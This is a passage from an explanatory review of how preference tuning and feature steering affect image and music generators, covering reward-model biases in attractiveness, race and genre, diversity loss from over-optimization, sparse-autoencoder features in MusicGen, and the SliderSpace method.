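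The bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked PixArt-α, another image generator, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then applied ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise an image starts from to raise the image's reward score. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward for matching the prompt should have kept the face unattractive.

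ReNO leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it shows which way a reward pushes, but not what preference tuning would do. The team therefore tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training. The faces also became noticeably younger and more female.

They then tried to correct the scores. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

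Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ so that Ŝ stayed close to S but contained as little information as possible about A. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is easy to apply, but like the veto against photorealism, it requires someone to notice the bias first. It also requires a way to measure the bias, so a similar correction for "sad" or "strange" would need a separate measurement for each.

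### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether rewards change who appears in a picture. Their prompts, such as "A photo of a doctor", named no race or gender. They searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, then optimized that noise for a higher reward. With HPS as the reward, 89.2 percent of the images that began with a non-White subject ended with a White one. The figure was 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. The vast majority of images that began with a White subject still had one at the end.

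CLIP has no preference training, so its result suggests that preference data is not the only source of the bias. The team also used CLIP to measure the bias, assigning each subject to a group by comparing CLIP embeddings with those of real people's portraits. Optimizing an image for CLIP, or for HPS, which is a version of CLIP, might change its embedding more than it changes how the person looks to a human viewer.

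In a second test, which avoids this problem, the team scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking doesn't just reflect an association between White faces and praise. A generator tuned on these scores would probably show more White people and fewer Asian people when a prompt doesn't specify race, but the team didn't tune one.

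Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. PickScore did well on the gloomy and blurry prompts, so a reward model can judge unusual requests accurately and still be unfair in other respects.

### Flux Krea and Nano Banana

The best counter-evidence is two generators that followed the unusual prompts well. The company Krea built Flux Krea to avoid the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny, bright images with waxy skin and too much background blur. Krea started with a version of Flux without aesthetic tuning and tuned it to its own team's taste. Flux Krea's HPSv3 score fell by 4.4 points on the unusual prompts, the largest fall among the four Flux models.

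Krea says that averaging tastes produces blandness. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) reports the company's findings that fewer than 1 million carefully chosen examples were enough and that mixing different preferences led back to simple symmetric compositions and soft textures. In the garden example, mixed preferences gave the majority's favorite nearly all of the output. Krea describes a different result, a compromise that neither side likes, which can happen when a picture can lie anywhere between two tastes.

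Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the model as "opinionated" in its taste but reports that it performs on par with the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests.

Guo and colleagues suggest that Flux Krea succeeded either because it started from an untuned model and was only lightly tuned, or because its more specific taste preserved some flexibility. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Someone could test them by tuning the same raw model twice, once on one team's choices and once on choices pooled from many people. Under either explanation, Krea's team chose the default look, and users with different tastes have no more say in it than before. Krea has since released Krea 2 with a raw version without post-training, so users can train adapters on a model that doesn't already have the company's taste.

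Nano Banana, Google's commercial image generator, followed the unusual prompts best by a wide margin. Its ordinary images averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, about the same as Flux Dev's, while its unusual ones averaged 2.7. A generator can therefore make polished pictures by default and still make an ugly one on request. Google hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it had less preference tuning, a better reward, or more training in following instructions.

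### Is a pleasing default good enough?

The obvious practical defense of aesthetic tuning is that most people who ask for a picture of a table set for dinner want an attractive one and shouldn't have to say so. Developers might also regard blur and noise as technical faults and not mind if their generator has trouble producing them.

Guo and colleagues reply that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience for the majority's. They compare generators to Photoshop, where a ban on blur would seem absurd, and argue that people choose AI tools for the control they give. They concede that a lack of clarity, unlike the other properties they tested, could count as a technical fault, but photographers use blur to suggest motion or mood. They also reject safety as a justification, since a picture of grief or decay doesn't harm people the way incitement does.

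The two sides are closer than this suggests. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default if it also follows explicit requests for something else. Nano Banana does both, so users with majority tastes needn't give up anything. Their term for the current approach, "aesthetic authoritarianism", seems too strong when people who dislike DanceFlux can switch to Nano Banana or Flux Krea. It would fit better if every major developer tuned on the same few reward models.

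Following explicit requests doesn't fix a generator's defaults, however. Someone who types "a photo of a doctor" hasn't asked for the doctor to be White or attractive, but a generator that follows every instruction could still show nearly every user a doctor who is both.

The prompts are the weakest part of the case. One asked for a motorcycle race in an image that "lacks clear intent" and has no prominent main object. Few artists would type this, since it began, roughly, as a rater's complaint. The dark street and the angry faces are more natural requests, and HPSv3 or DanceFlux failed on those as well. Prompts written by working illustrators and photographers would show how often real users run into the problem.

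## A piano music model trained on predicted beauty scores

Developers can tune a music generator, like an image generator, on a model's predictions of what people like. Much of this work follows MusicRL (2024), which Herremans and Roy call the first music system tuned on human feedback at scale. Its preference data is private, and few research groups could collect as much. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) avoided the need for such data by using Audiobox Aesthetics, Meta's existing model for predicting how people rate recordings. Listeners enjoyed the music more after the generator was trained briefly, but much longer training made the pieces resemble one another.

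### The training loop

The generator is a small language model that writes piano music as MIDI, a format that stores the pitch, timing and loudness of notes but no sound. Audiobox can rate only sound, so each round of training has to turn the notes into audio:

1. A program makes up eight prompts, each with a random tempo and time signature.
2. The generator writes eight pieces for each prompt, 64 in all.
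3. A synthesizer plays the pieces with recorded samples of a Yamaha piano, and the program cuts each one to ten seconds.
4. Audiobox predicts how much people would enjoy each piece, on a ten-point scale.
5. Training makes pieces that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

The last step uses GRPO, the algorithm that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapt to images. It subtracts the group's average from each piece's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a piece that scores 7 counts as +2. A KL penalty (β = 0.04) keeps the generator near its starting point. The 200 rounds took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so a hobbyist could tune a model this way.

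Audiobox also rates production quality, complexity and usefulness as source material. Jonason and colleagues trained only on enjoyment, but the other three ratings rose too. The enjoyment rating depends on the instrument as well as the notes. Ten pieces averaged 5.35 with one set of piano samples and 6.60 with another, a difference about as large as the improvement listeners later reported.

### More notes and fewer pauses

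The team compared 1,000 pieces the generator made before tuning with 1,000 it made after. The tuned pieces had more notes, more of them sounding at once, and a wider range of pitches with more low notes. They were quieter on average but varied more in loudness. Beats without notes almost disappeared.

Some of these changes add variety within a piece, since the untuned generator sometimes kept the same loudness throughout. But the pieces also became more alike in density. The untuned generator sometimes produced only a few notes, while the tuned one usually produced around 70. Some of the sparse pieces were probably failures, and a few were silent. Still, a composer who wanted long rests would have fewer suitable pieces to choose from.

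Fourteen people from a computer science department at a European university then rated excerpts of about ten seconds on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating rose from about 4.1 for the untuned model to 5.3 for the tuned one, a gain of 1.22 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.83. The gain varied between listeners, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87 points. If these gains follow a bell curve, about 8 percent of such listeners would prefer the untuned music, although 14 people are too few to estimate this well. Each person heard only 30 excerpts, half from each model, so the test provides little evidence about whether a thousand pieces would sound alike.

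### Training for too long

Jonason and colleagues next trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, and then for 1,000 rounds without the KL penalty. Predicted enjoyment kept rising. To check diversity, they averaged the piano rolls (grids of pitch against time) of 1,000 pieces. Varied pieces average to a blur, but the longer training produced distinct patterns, which means the same notes kept appearing at the same moments. This happened even though the prompts had random tempos and time signatures.

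The team concludes that too much optimization "dramatically reduces diversity", but gives no figure for the loss, so we can't compare its size with the loss of art styles in FLUX. The listening test left out the overtrained models, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed those models' individual pieces less.

Even after 200 rounds, the generator's pieces often scored higher than recordings by famous pianists. Audiobox's enjoyment score was 7.60 for Vladimir Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz, 7.48 for Oscar Peterson, 5.96 for a John Cage sonata for prepared piano, and 3.24 for silence. Jonason and colleagues sensibly treat the generator's high scores as a sign of Audiobox's limits, not as evidence that their small model plays better than the pianists.

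### Whose enjoyment the score predicts

Audiobox was trained on people's ratings of ten-second clips and predicts the average rating. Its scores therefore can't reflect disagreement between listeners or how a musical idea develops over several minutes. Jonason and colleagues also note that its developers did not disclose the raters' cultural background or musical training, or which music they rated, so outsiders can't tell whose enjoyment the piano model learned to increase.

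Some evidence suggests that scores of this kind tend to be higher for popular styles. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) cites a finding that aesthetic predictors give higher scores to tracks with features such as a "punchy kick" or "synth". *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) compared each track's closeness to pop with its predicted aesthetic score and found a rank correlation of 0.88 on one collection and 0.81 on another, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

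People might like pop more, so the study also compared the predictions with human choices. On one dataset, listeners chose pop over jazz in 46 percent of comparisons, but the scorer predicted 62 percent. They chose pop over classical music in 68 percent, compared with a predicted 81 percent. The prediction for pop against hip-hop was nearly right, at 82 percent compared with 83. The scorer overestimated how often listeners chose pop over jazz and classical music, but not over hip-hop. Preference tuning could then increase this bias toward pop further.

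### Rewarding a whole collection

SMART scores each piece separately, so a piece gets no credit for being different from the rest. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can also reward a whole set of outputs, and applies it to a diffusion model that generates 32 seconds of instrumental music from a written description.

One of their rewards is based on Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares two collections of recordings. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers. If μ is a collection's average and Σ its covariance, which describes how the numbers vary, then

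FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

For a single number, such as tempo, FAD is the squared difference between the real and generated averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose real songs average 120 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 30. A generator that always writes at 120 has the right average but no spread, so its FAD is 0 + 30² = 900. A lower FAD is better, and this generator could improve by writing some faster and slower songs.

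Bai and colleagues also tried a per-song version, which cuts one song into chunks and compares them with the whole reference collection. Every song then has the same target, whatever the other songs sound like. In the tempo example, each song would score best if its tempo averaged 120.

A score for a whole set of songs doesn't show which songs raised it. DRAGON therefore generates two songs for each prompt and puts one in each of two sets. It then goes through the prompts one by one, swapping the two songs whenever that raises the score of the set that started higher. Training moves the generator toward the songs in this better set and away from those in the other.

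The effect on variety, measured by Vendi score, depended strongly on the type of reward:

| Reward | Change in Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Per-song FAD (average of several runs) | −17.7% |
| Whole-collection FAD (average of several runs) | −3.2% |
| Vendi score itself | +40.8% |

The team calculated these scores from 2,185 songs, one for each prompt, so the scores measure variety across prompts, not how much the songs would differ if a user repeated the same prompt.

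Preserving variety reduced the gain in predicted aesthetics. The tuned model's songs beat the original's on that measure about 60 percent of the time with per-song FAD, compared with about 54 percent with whole-collection FAD. Rewarding the Vendi score alone distorted the music. But choosing at random between the Vendi and aesthetics rewards at each training step improved both measured variety and predicted aesthetics.

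In a listening test with 21 people and five-second clips, the model tuned on predicted aesthetics beat the original 60 percent of the time, and one tuned on per-song FAD beat it 61 percent of the time. The test didn't include a model tuned on whole-collection FAD or Vendi score, so there is no human evidence that the more varied music sounds good.

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with per-clip scores. They repeatedly trained a generator on the best-scoring tenth of its own output. At the highest learning rate, the output's average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but its distance from a collection of real music grew from 1.76 to 2.43. They attribute the drift to the score, which has no term for how the output as a whole compares with real music.

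Whole-collection rewards give power to whoever chooses the reference collection. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, the target was a collection of music licensed by Adobe. The tuned model was closer than the original to that collection in 74 percent of test samples, but closer than the original to a second collection in only 30 percent. In principle, the target could be a community archive, and people could then use recordings to tune a model toward their musical tradition without needing a majority of raters to favor it. Bai and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the network that compares recordings could detect the differences that matter in that tradition.

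### Listener preferences by genre

In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report listeners' preferences separately for each genre, which is unusual. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions and scored them for fit with the text, production quality (using Audiobox) and musical consistency. They kept pairs in which one clip was much better on one score and better on the other two, then used about 90,000 such pairs for DPO.

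Listeners compared clips from the tuned and original models on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the tuned one. These are some of the results:

| Genre | Average preference |
|---|---|
| All genres | 0.22 ± 0.13 |
| Funk | 0.63 ± 0.24 |
| Latin | 0.53 ± 0.34 |
| Electronic | 0.37 ± 0.19 |
| Indian | 0.34 ± 0.39 |
| Pop | 0.27 ± 0.22 |
| Jazz | 0.24 ± 0.22 |
| Rock | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
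| Classical | 0.08 ± 0.44 |
| Other | 0.08 ± 0.13 |

Ziv and colleagues conclude that tuning improved every genre that was frequent in the test set. All 18 categories had positive averages, but the margin of error excludes zero for only eight, which include Latin music but not Indian music.

Rare genres have no results of their own. Each comparison had five answers, and the team dropped every genre with fewer than 20, so a genre needed at least four of the 100 prompts to appear. The prompts included a Turkish folk piece and a didgeridoo performance, but neither tradition is reported separately. They may be in "other", which had one of the smallest gains.

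The musical consistency score could also penalize some traditions. It reduced the average tempo variation within a clip from 7.77 to 6.00 beats per minute. Replacing it with Audiobox's enjoyment rating, the reward in SMART, increased the variation to 8.19. Ziv and colleagues count a steadier tempo as an improvement, which is reasonable for funk. But the alap that opens many performances of Indian classical music has no regular beat, so rewarding steadiness could push a generator away from it.

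Tuning also made the music statistically less like a collection of real recordings, with the smaller model's FAD on a public test set rising from 2.70 to 6.47. This shows that listeners can prefer music that is less like real music. The rise doesn't prove that variety fell, because FAD combines a change in the average with a change in spread.

### Which traditions the data cover

Non-Western music is already scarce in music datasets before preference tuning begins. The survey of evaluation metrics cites an analysis of 152 papers that introduced music datasets, which found that only 5.7 percent of the music came from non-Western genres. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that audio generators remain biased toward Western training data and do worse on underrepresented traditions.

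Formats and labels add to the problem. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that MIDI is built around Western pitch and rhythm, so it represents microtones and unmetered music poorly. SMART's piano model therefore couldn't represent some traditions well, whatever reward it was trained on. *Who Gets Heard?* also objects to labels such as "world" and "ethnic", which combine very different traditions while electronic dance music gets many precise subgenres. The single "Indian" category in Ziv and colleagues' results has a similar weakness.

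*Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of finished systems. It used prompts based on artists from 79 countries to generate about 73,000 tracks with the 2025 versions of four commercial systems (Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion), then compared the tracks with real music by those artists. On one measure of distance from the real music, Suno scored 6.6 for Northern America and 12.4 for Sub-Saharan Africa, while Udio scored 5.8 and 9.6. All four systems also did relatively badly on music from Northern Africa and Southern Asia.

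Some requests for regional styles produced music closer to mainstream genres. Suno's ghazals, a form of sung poetry, were closer to real pop than to real ghazals. Mureka's music was closer to pop and rock for five of the six regional genres with the worst scores. The prompts could explain part of this, since the team's sample prompt for a Turkish band listed "pop/rock" alongside folk and Sufi music. Opera and Australian pub rock also did badly, while K-pop did about as well as the mainstream genres, so the problem isn't purely one of Western versus non-Western music.

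These systems are closed, so Solak and colleagues couldn't compare versions from before and after preference tuning. The gaps may come entirely from the original training data, or tuning may have widened or narrowed them.

The musical traditions covered by the preference data are just as hard to identify. Kim and colleagues combined four public datasets with judgments from website users, crowdworkers and professional musicians, but these categories don't show which music the raters know well. They list weak coverage of vocal music among the limitations but don't mention musical traditions. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer system, describes experts ranking groups of four clips. The system's developers kept only the pair with the largest gap from each group, about 2,000 pairs in all. Like HPSv3's filter for agreement, this makes the data cleaner but discards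 close comparisons.

Herremans and Roy call for open preference datasets that span many cultures, and for evaluation methods developed with ethnomusicologists. No known study has asked listeners who know a non-Western tradition to judge a generator's attempts at it before and after preference tuning. Ziv and colleagues' "Indian" result comes closest, but it measures which clips hired annotators preferred, not whether the music was faithful to any Indian tradition. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could prompt the untuned and tuned versions of an open model for ghazals and soukous, a Central African dance music, and have listeners from those traditions judge the results without knowing which version made them.

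## Musical features found inside MusicGen

Feature steering can shape music without anyone rating it first. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) looked for features in MusicGen, a text-to-music model that Meta released in 2023. They found thousands, including ones for taiko drums and baroque harpsichord, and showed that adding some of them during generation audibly changes the music. But their procedure discards rare features, which is a problem for minority styles, and they did not measure whether steering makes a set of outputs more varied.

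### Sorting a million features

Like MusicLM, MusicGen generates audio in small units, each covering about 20 milliseconds. Singh and colleagues ran about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long, through the large and small versions of the model without text prompts. They recorded the activations at five layers of each version and trained four sparse autoencoders per layer. The autoencoders differed in dictionary size, with the largest having 65,536 features, and in how many features could be active at once (32 or 100).

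The dictionaries had about 1.1 million entries in total, too many to check by ear, so the team kept only features that were active in 1 to 25 percent of a set of validation clips. They considered features above this range too general to interpret and those below it too rare. This left 4,697 features, half of them from a single autoencoder on an early layer of the large model. Only 170 came from the small model, so newer and larger generators may well have more features that people can interpret.

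### Familiar sounds and sounds without a name

The team labeled each feature in two ways, using the ten clips with the highest average activation. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, listened to the clips joined together and proposed tags and an overall name. Essentia, a library of audio classifiers, picked the most likely tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. The team used CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, to score how well each label fit the clips.

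Eighty people then checked the labels, 40 for each method. They heard three clips per feature, picked the best label from a list, and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. These ratings don't show whether someone who knew the music well would agree with the label.

Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, give a reason to distrust some automatic labels. They had a later version of Gemini and a professional music producer describe features from one of the MusicGen autoencoders. The two mostly agreed about features associated with high human ratings. For features associated with low ratings, Gemini repeatedly gave genre names where the producer heard faults. It described one feature as calm classical music, while the producer heard random high-frequency noise. Someone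 who chose that feature by its label could add noise to the music.

Singh and colleagues labeled their showcase examples by hand. The taiko feature responds to taiko and other low-pitched drums, and the harpsichord feature also responds to similar cues in baroque string writing. Other features respond to hardstyle techno and rock guitar solos.

Some features have no standard name. One responds to a single sustained note on any instrument, and another to wavering, bell-like sounds. A third responds to romantic pop piano with the stiff timing and even loudness typical of MIDI. Features like these could help users request sounds they can't easily describe in a prompt. *MusGU+* (2026) cites research in which musicians had trouble putting their intentions into prompts, especially for timing, arrangement and expressive detail.

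### Adding a feature to "Simple melody"

To test steering, Singh and colleagues gave the large model the prompt "Simple melody" and generated two clips from the same random starting point. They left one unsteered and, for the other, added one feature at one layer at full strength, meaning the feature's highest activation in its top clips. They counted steering as successful if the steered clip was closer than the unsteered one to the feature's own ten examples, as measured by CLAP.

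Steering succeeded for 268 of 1,071 features (25 percent), with rates from 15 to 35 percent across six autoencoders. For the other features, the steered clip was no closer to the examples than the unsteered one. Some of these features might have worked at a lower strength, which the team did not try. But some of the successes may be due to chance, because the automatic test counted any increase in similarity, however small, and included no comparison with random directions.

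In a listening study, ten people each received ten sets of clips. Each set had an example of the target sound and three candidates: an unsteered clip, a steered clip, and a clip steered with equal strength in a random direction. Listeners matched the steered clip to the target in 66 of the 100 trials and each of the other two in 17. Guessing would have given about 33 for each.

The effect is therefore audible, but the clips came from the 50 most steerable features, fewer than 5 percent of those tested. Singh and colleagues present the result only as evidence that steerable features exist. They also didn't evaluate whether the steered music sounded good.

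### The 1 percent rule and rare traditions

The filter's lower limit could easily hide a minority tradition. Suppose a validation set has 10,000 clips, and 60 of them are gamelan, the percussion orchestra music of Indonesia. A feature that responds only to gamelan would be active in 0.6 percent of the clips, so the filter would discard it before anyone heard what it does, even though labeling uses only ten clips.

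Some lower limit is reasonable, because a feature that is active in a dozen clips may respond to one album or to a recording fault. But Singh and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic, and the earlier work they cite for them studied a protein model. They also report that most features were rarely active before filtering, so the exact limit probably matters a great deal.

Some less common traditions did pass the filter. Besides the taiko feature, the team found one they call "Eastern European Folk Wind Music", a label broad enough to cover many separate traditions. A feature that responds to several related styles is more likely to reach the filter's 1 percent threshold than one that responds to a single style, so a user who wants one village's wedding music may only be able to ask for music from the wider region.

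The upper limit also excludes features that users might want to turn down. A feature for a steady beat or Western tuning, if one existed, would probably be active in more than a quarter of the clips and so be excluded, even though turning it down might be a good way to move the model away from its usual output.

The filter can also discard useful information. Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the twelfth layer of the small MusicGen. A model using only these features predicted experts' ratings of music with a correlation of 0.79 on one dataset. Singh and colleagues counted no features that passed the filter from an autoencoder of that size at that layer. Their count doesn't show whether the features were too rare or too common.

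A discarded feature is much easier to recover than a style lost in preference tuning, because it is still in the dictionary and a researcher can lower the limit and look again. A few motivated people could also check one autoencoder's features by ear. Singh and colleagues estimate that playing ten clips for each of 655 features would take about 18 hours, which is too slow to repeat for dozens of autoencoders.

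Lowering the limit won't help if the autoencoder never learned a feature for the tradition. Jørgensen and Hansen expect dictionaries to favor frequent topics, and that applies here too. Chance may also affect which features an autoencoder learns. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders on two speech models from different random starting points, and just over half of the features stayed the same. In MusicGen, three different autoencoders on the same layer all learned a feature for distorted rock, but that is a common style. An autoencoder also can't reveal a tradition that the generator hasn't learned.

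### Finding a feature by name

Even if a musical tradition has a feature, users may not find it by typing the tradition's name. Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, studied this problem in music search, where a user might ask for similar songs with more piano or without guitar. They trained autoencoders on models that represent music and text in a shared space. The simplest way to find the right feature is to pick the one whose direction is closest to the typed word.

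Features chosen that way were hardly better than chance at detecting the concept in recordings, partly because concepts were usually spread over several features. Searching instead for a small group of features that together reproduce the concept and still resemble real audio raised the AUROC for detection from about 0.5 (chance) to between 0.65 and 0.8.

The paper tests only the 20 most common tags in its dataset and warns that the method may fail for rare or abstract concepts. For a rare musical tradition, it may be better to start with recordings and see which features they activate.

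### Controls that someone defines in advance

Other researchers begin with a musical property and look for it inside the model. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studies the compressed representations that audio generators work with, instead of the generators' own layers. The team trained simple classifiers to read pitch, loudness and timbre from the autoencoders' features. The classifiers were most accurate for pitch, at 75 to 87 percent, but reached only 17 to 46 percent for timbre. By running the classifiers in reverse, the team could edit a recording, such as by pushing a chorale toward a particular note. They say the edits largely preserved the other properties, but they did no listening test.

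The pitch categories are the notes of the Western scale, so the control has no setting for a pitch between C and C sharp. The 31 hours of training audio were Bach chorales, pop and rock singing, drums, guitar and classical piano. A control like this could leave out microtonal music even if the generator can produce it. Finer pitch categories and different recordings might fix that.

Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, steered the large MusicGen with directions learned from synthetic examples of music theory. They also tried naming the property in the prompt. These are the percentages of clips in which a classifier detected the requested property, with steering at the highest strength they report:

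| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8.3 | 43.6 | 82.4 | 95.2 |
| Interval | 8.3 | 10.4 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Chord type | 25.0 | 26.7 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Scale | 14.3 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
| Chord progression | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

Steering was far better than prompting for individual notes, but slightly worse for scales, where it barely beat chance. This is discouraging for musical traditions that depend on particular scales, although the test covered only Western scales. The classifiers were the same type of model as those that supplied the steering directions, which may inflate the results.

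### A newer generator and more experienced listeners

MusicGen is old by the field's standards. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the newer ACE-Step. To find the layers that matter, they first gave a single layer a different prompt from the rest of the model and checked whether the music changed to match it. Two of the 24 layers that take in the prompt had most of the influence, so the team trained autoencoders on those two.

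The benchmark covers nine controls, such as piano, tempo and jazz versus rock. A method scores well if it strengthens the requested property while changing little else. Autoencoder features had the highest average score (0.118), compared with ordinary steering vectors (0.104), trained sliders (0.086) and the best prompt-based method (0.084). The lead over steering vectors is smaller than the margin of error.

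The team built each of these "features" by adding together the features that best separated prompts with a property from prompts without it. The one for mood combined 500 features from one layer and 10 from the other. A control made of 510 features is hard to interpret. Choosing them also required prompts that named the property, so this method can't offer users the nameless sounds that Singh and colleagues found.

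In the listening study, 32 people moved a slider and rated how well the music took on more piano, a female voice or a faster tempo without sounding unnatural. The average ratings out of 5, grouped by how listeners rated their own musical skill, were:

| Method (applied to the two key layers) | Lower skill | Higher skill |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| Steering vector | 3.23 | 3.40 |
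| Steering vector using only the most consistent activations | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Changing the prompt partway through | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| Adding the difference between predictions for two opposite prompts | 3.38 | 2.71 |

More skilled listeners gave the last two methods lower ratings than less skilled listeners did, perhaps because they noticed more flaws. The team calls the more skilled group "trained musicians", but it includes everyone who rated themselves at or above the middle of a five-point scale. Only one of the 32 rated themselves a professional. The autoencoder features did about equally well in both groups and never got the highest rating.

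Staniszewski and colleagues point out that their method for locating the important layers can't work for anything the model can't generate from a prompt. All nine controls are common properties with ordinary names. Steering therefore gave users finer control over music they could already request, which is useful to a composer but doesn't widen the range of music the model can produce.

Musicians can also explore a model without feature names or a list of features. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) describes an instrument that lets players move a stylus across a tablet to hear different parts of an audio model's internal space. Musicians tried it in a series of workshops. A similar interface could let performers from a particular tradition listen to the features that the 1 percent rule removes and decide which are worth keeping.

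### Who chooses, and whether the music varies

Training an autoencoder requires no ratings, but people still choose the clips, the filter's limits and the features that users see. Ratings can influence that last choice. Li and colleagues found that features for string music, folk guitar and clear pop were associated with high ratings, and one for dissonant violin with low ratings. A developer who offered only the highly rated features would hide some deliberately dissonant music, for much the same reason that a preference-tuned model might avoid it.

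Neither Singh and colleagues nor the later steering experiments measured the diversity of the output. Adding the same feature to every clip could easily make the clips more alike, since it pushes them all toward the same examples. Using a different feature for each clip might make them more varied. Researchers could test both by generating 100 clips of "Simple melody" without steering, 100 with the taiko feature, and 100 with a different feature each time. They could then compare the Vendi scores of the three sets and ask listeners whether the steered clips still work as music.

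## Sliders that expose an image generator's own range of styles

None of the music experiments tested whether steering with a different feature each time makes a set of outputs more varied, but an image experiment comes close. The method in *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds the main ways a generator's pictures of one subject differ, then trains a slider for each. 72 percent of the time, people found pictures made with three random sliders switched on more diverse than those from a fast generator without sliders. The method favors common kinds of variation, and no one seems to have tried it on a generator before and after preference tuning.

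SliderSpace needs only a prompt, whereas Concept Sliders, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, requires someone to name a property, such as age or weather, before training a slider for it.

### From 5,000 images to a set of sliders

The generator first makes about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", starting from different random noise each time. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The team then trains one small adapter for each component.

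Let φ be an image's embedding without any slider, φᵢ its embedding with slider i attached, and vᵢ the i-th component. The loss is

Σᵢ [1 − cos(φᵢ − φ, vᵢ)]

A slider's share of the loss is 0 if it moves the image exactly along its component, 1 if it moves the image at right angles to it, and 2 if it moves the image the opposite way. The cosine doesn't depend on how far the image moves, which users set later with the slider's strength.

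The sliders differ because their targets are at right angles to one another. The loss doesn't compare the sliders directly, so two imperfect ones can still overlap. If each reaches a cosine of 0.8 with its own component, their effects could, in the worst case, have a cosine of 0.96 with each other. But the separate targets help. When the team trained sliders without them, many were redundant or useless. Sliders trained with the generator's raw output instead of CLIP's embeddings mostly changed color, texture and shape.

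Training 64 sliders takes just under two hours on one data-center graphics chip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each slider from pairs of images made with and without it. The names aren't always reliable. For example, one slider for "scientist" was named "Black Lab Technician", although the images could just as well show a scientist.

### Do people see more variety?

Most of the tests used SDXL-DMD, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Distillation trains a fast model to do in a few steps what a slower model does in many, and the fast model's images for one prompt usually become more alike. For each subject, the team trained 32 sliders and switched on three at random for each image, which allows 4,960 combinations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared grids of images. These are the shares of comparisons that SliderSpace won:

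| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with a language model's prompts | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Full SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

The second row matters because better prompting is the obvious, easier alternative. The images also scored higher on an automatic measure of variety, using 2,500 images per subject, and fit the prompt about as well as before.

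The first row may overstate what the method finds inside SDXL-DMD, because the 5,000 images for these subjects came from full SDXL. The sliders therefore partly transferred a slower model's range to a faster one. That transfer can't explain why the sliders also outperformed full SDXL, which suggests that random sliders show more variety than SDXL does by default.

### Comparison with 4,388 artist styles

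The team also tested how much of SDXL's range of artistic styles the method could find. ParrotZone, a community project, had cataloged 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate. Gandikota and colleagues trained 64 sliders on the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the results with images made using the artists' names. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images as FAD does for music.

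SliderSpace's images were closer to the artist collection than those from 64 hand-designed Concept Sliders, 4,388 style names suggested by language models, or the generic prompt. Ten SliderSpace sliders did as well as the 64 Concept Sliders, and using more than about 40 improved the results little.

Workers comparing nine-image grids judged SliderSpace's images more diverse than those made with real artists' names 54 percent of the time, and more useful 63 percent of the time. Compared with images made using the language models' style names, they judged SliderSpace's more diverse 73 percent of the time and more useful 67 percent of the time. In the sample questionnaire for this test, workers choose the grid that looks most "interesting and creative", so the diversity figures may partly reflect which pictures they liked.

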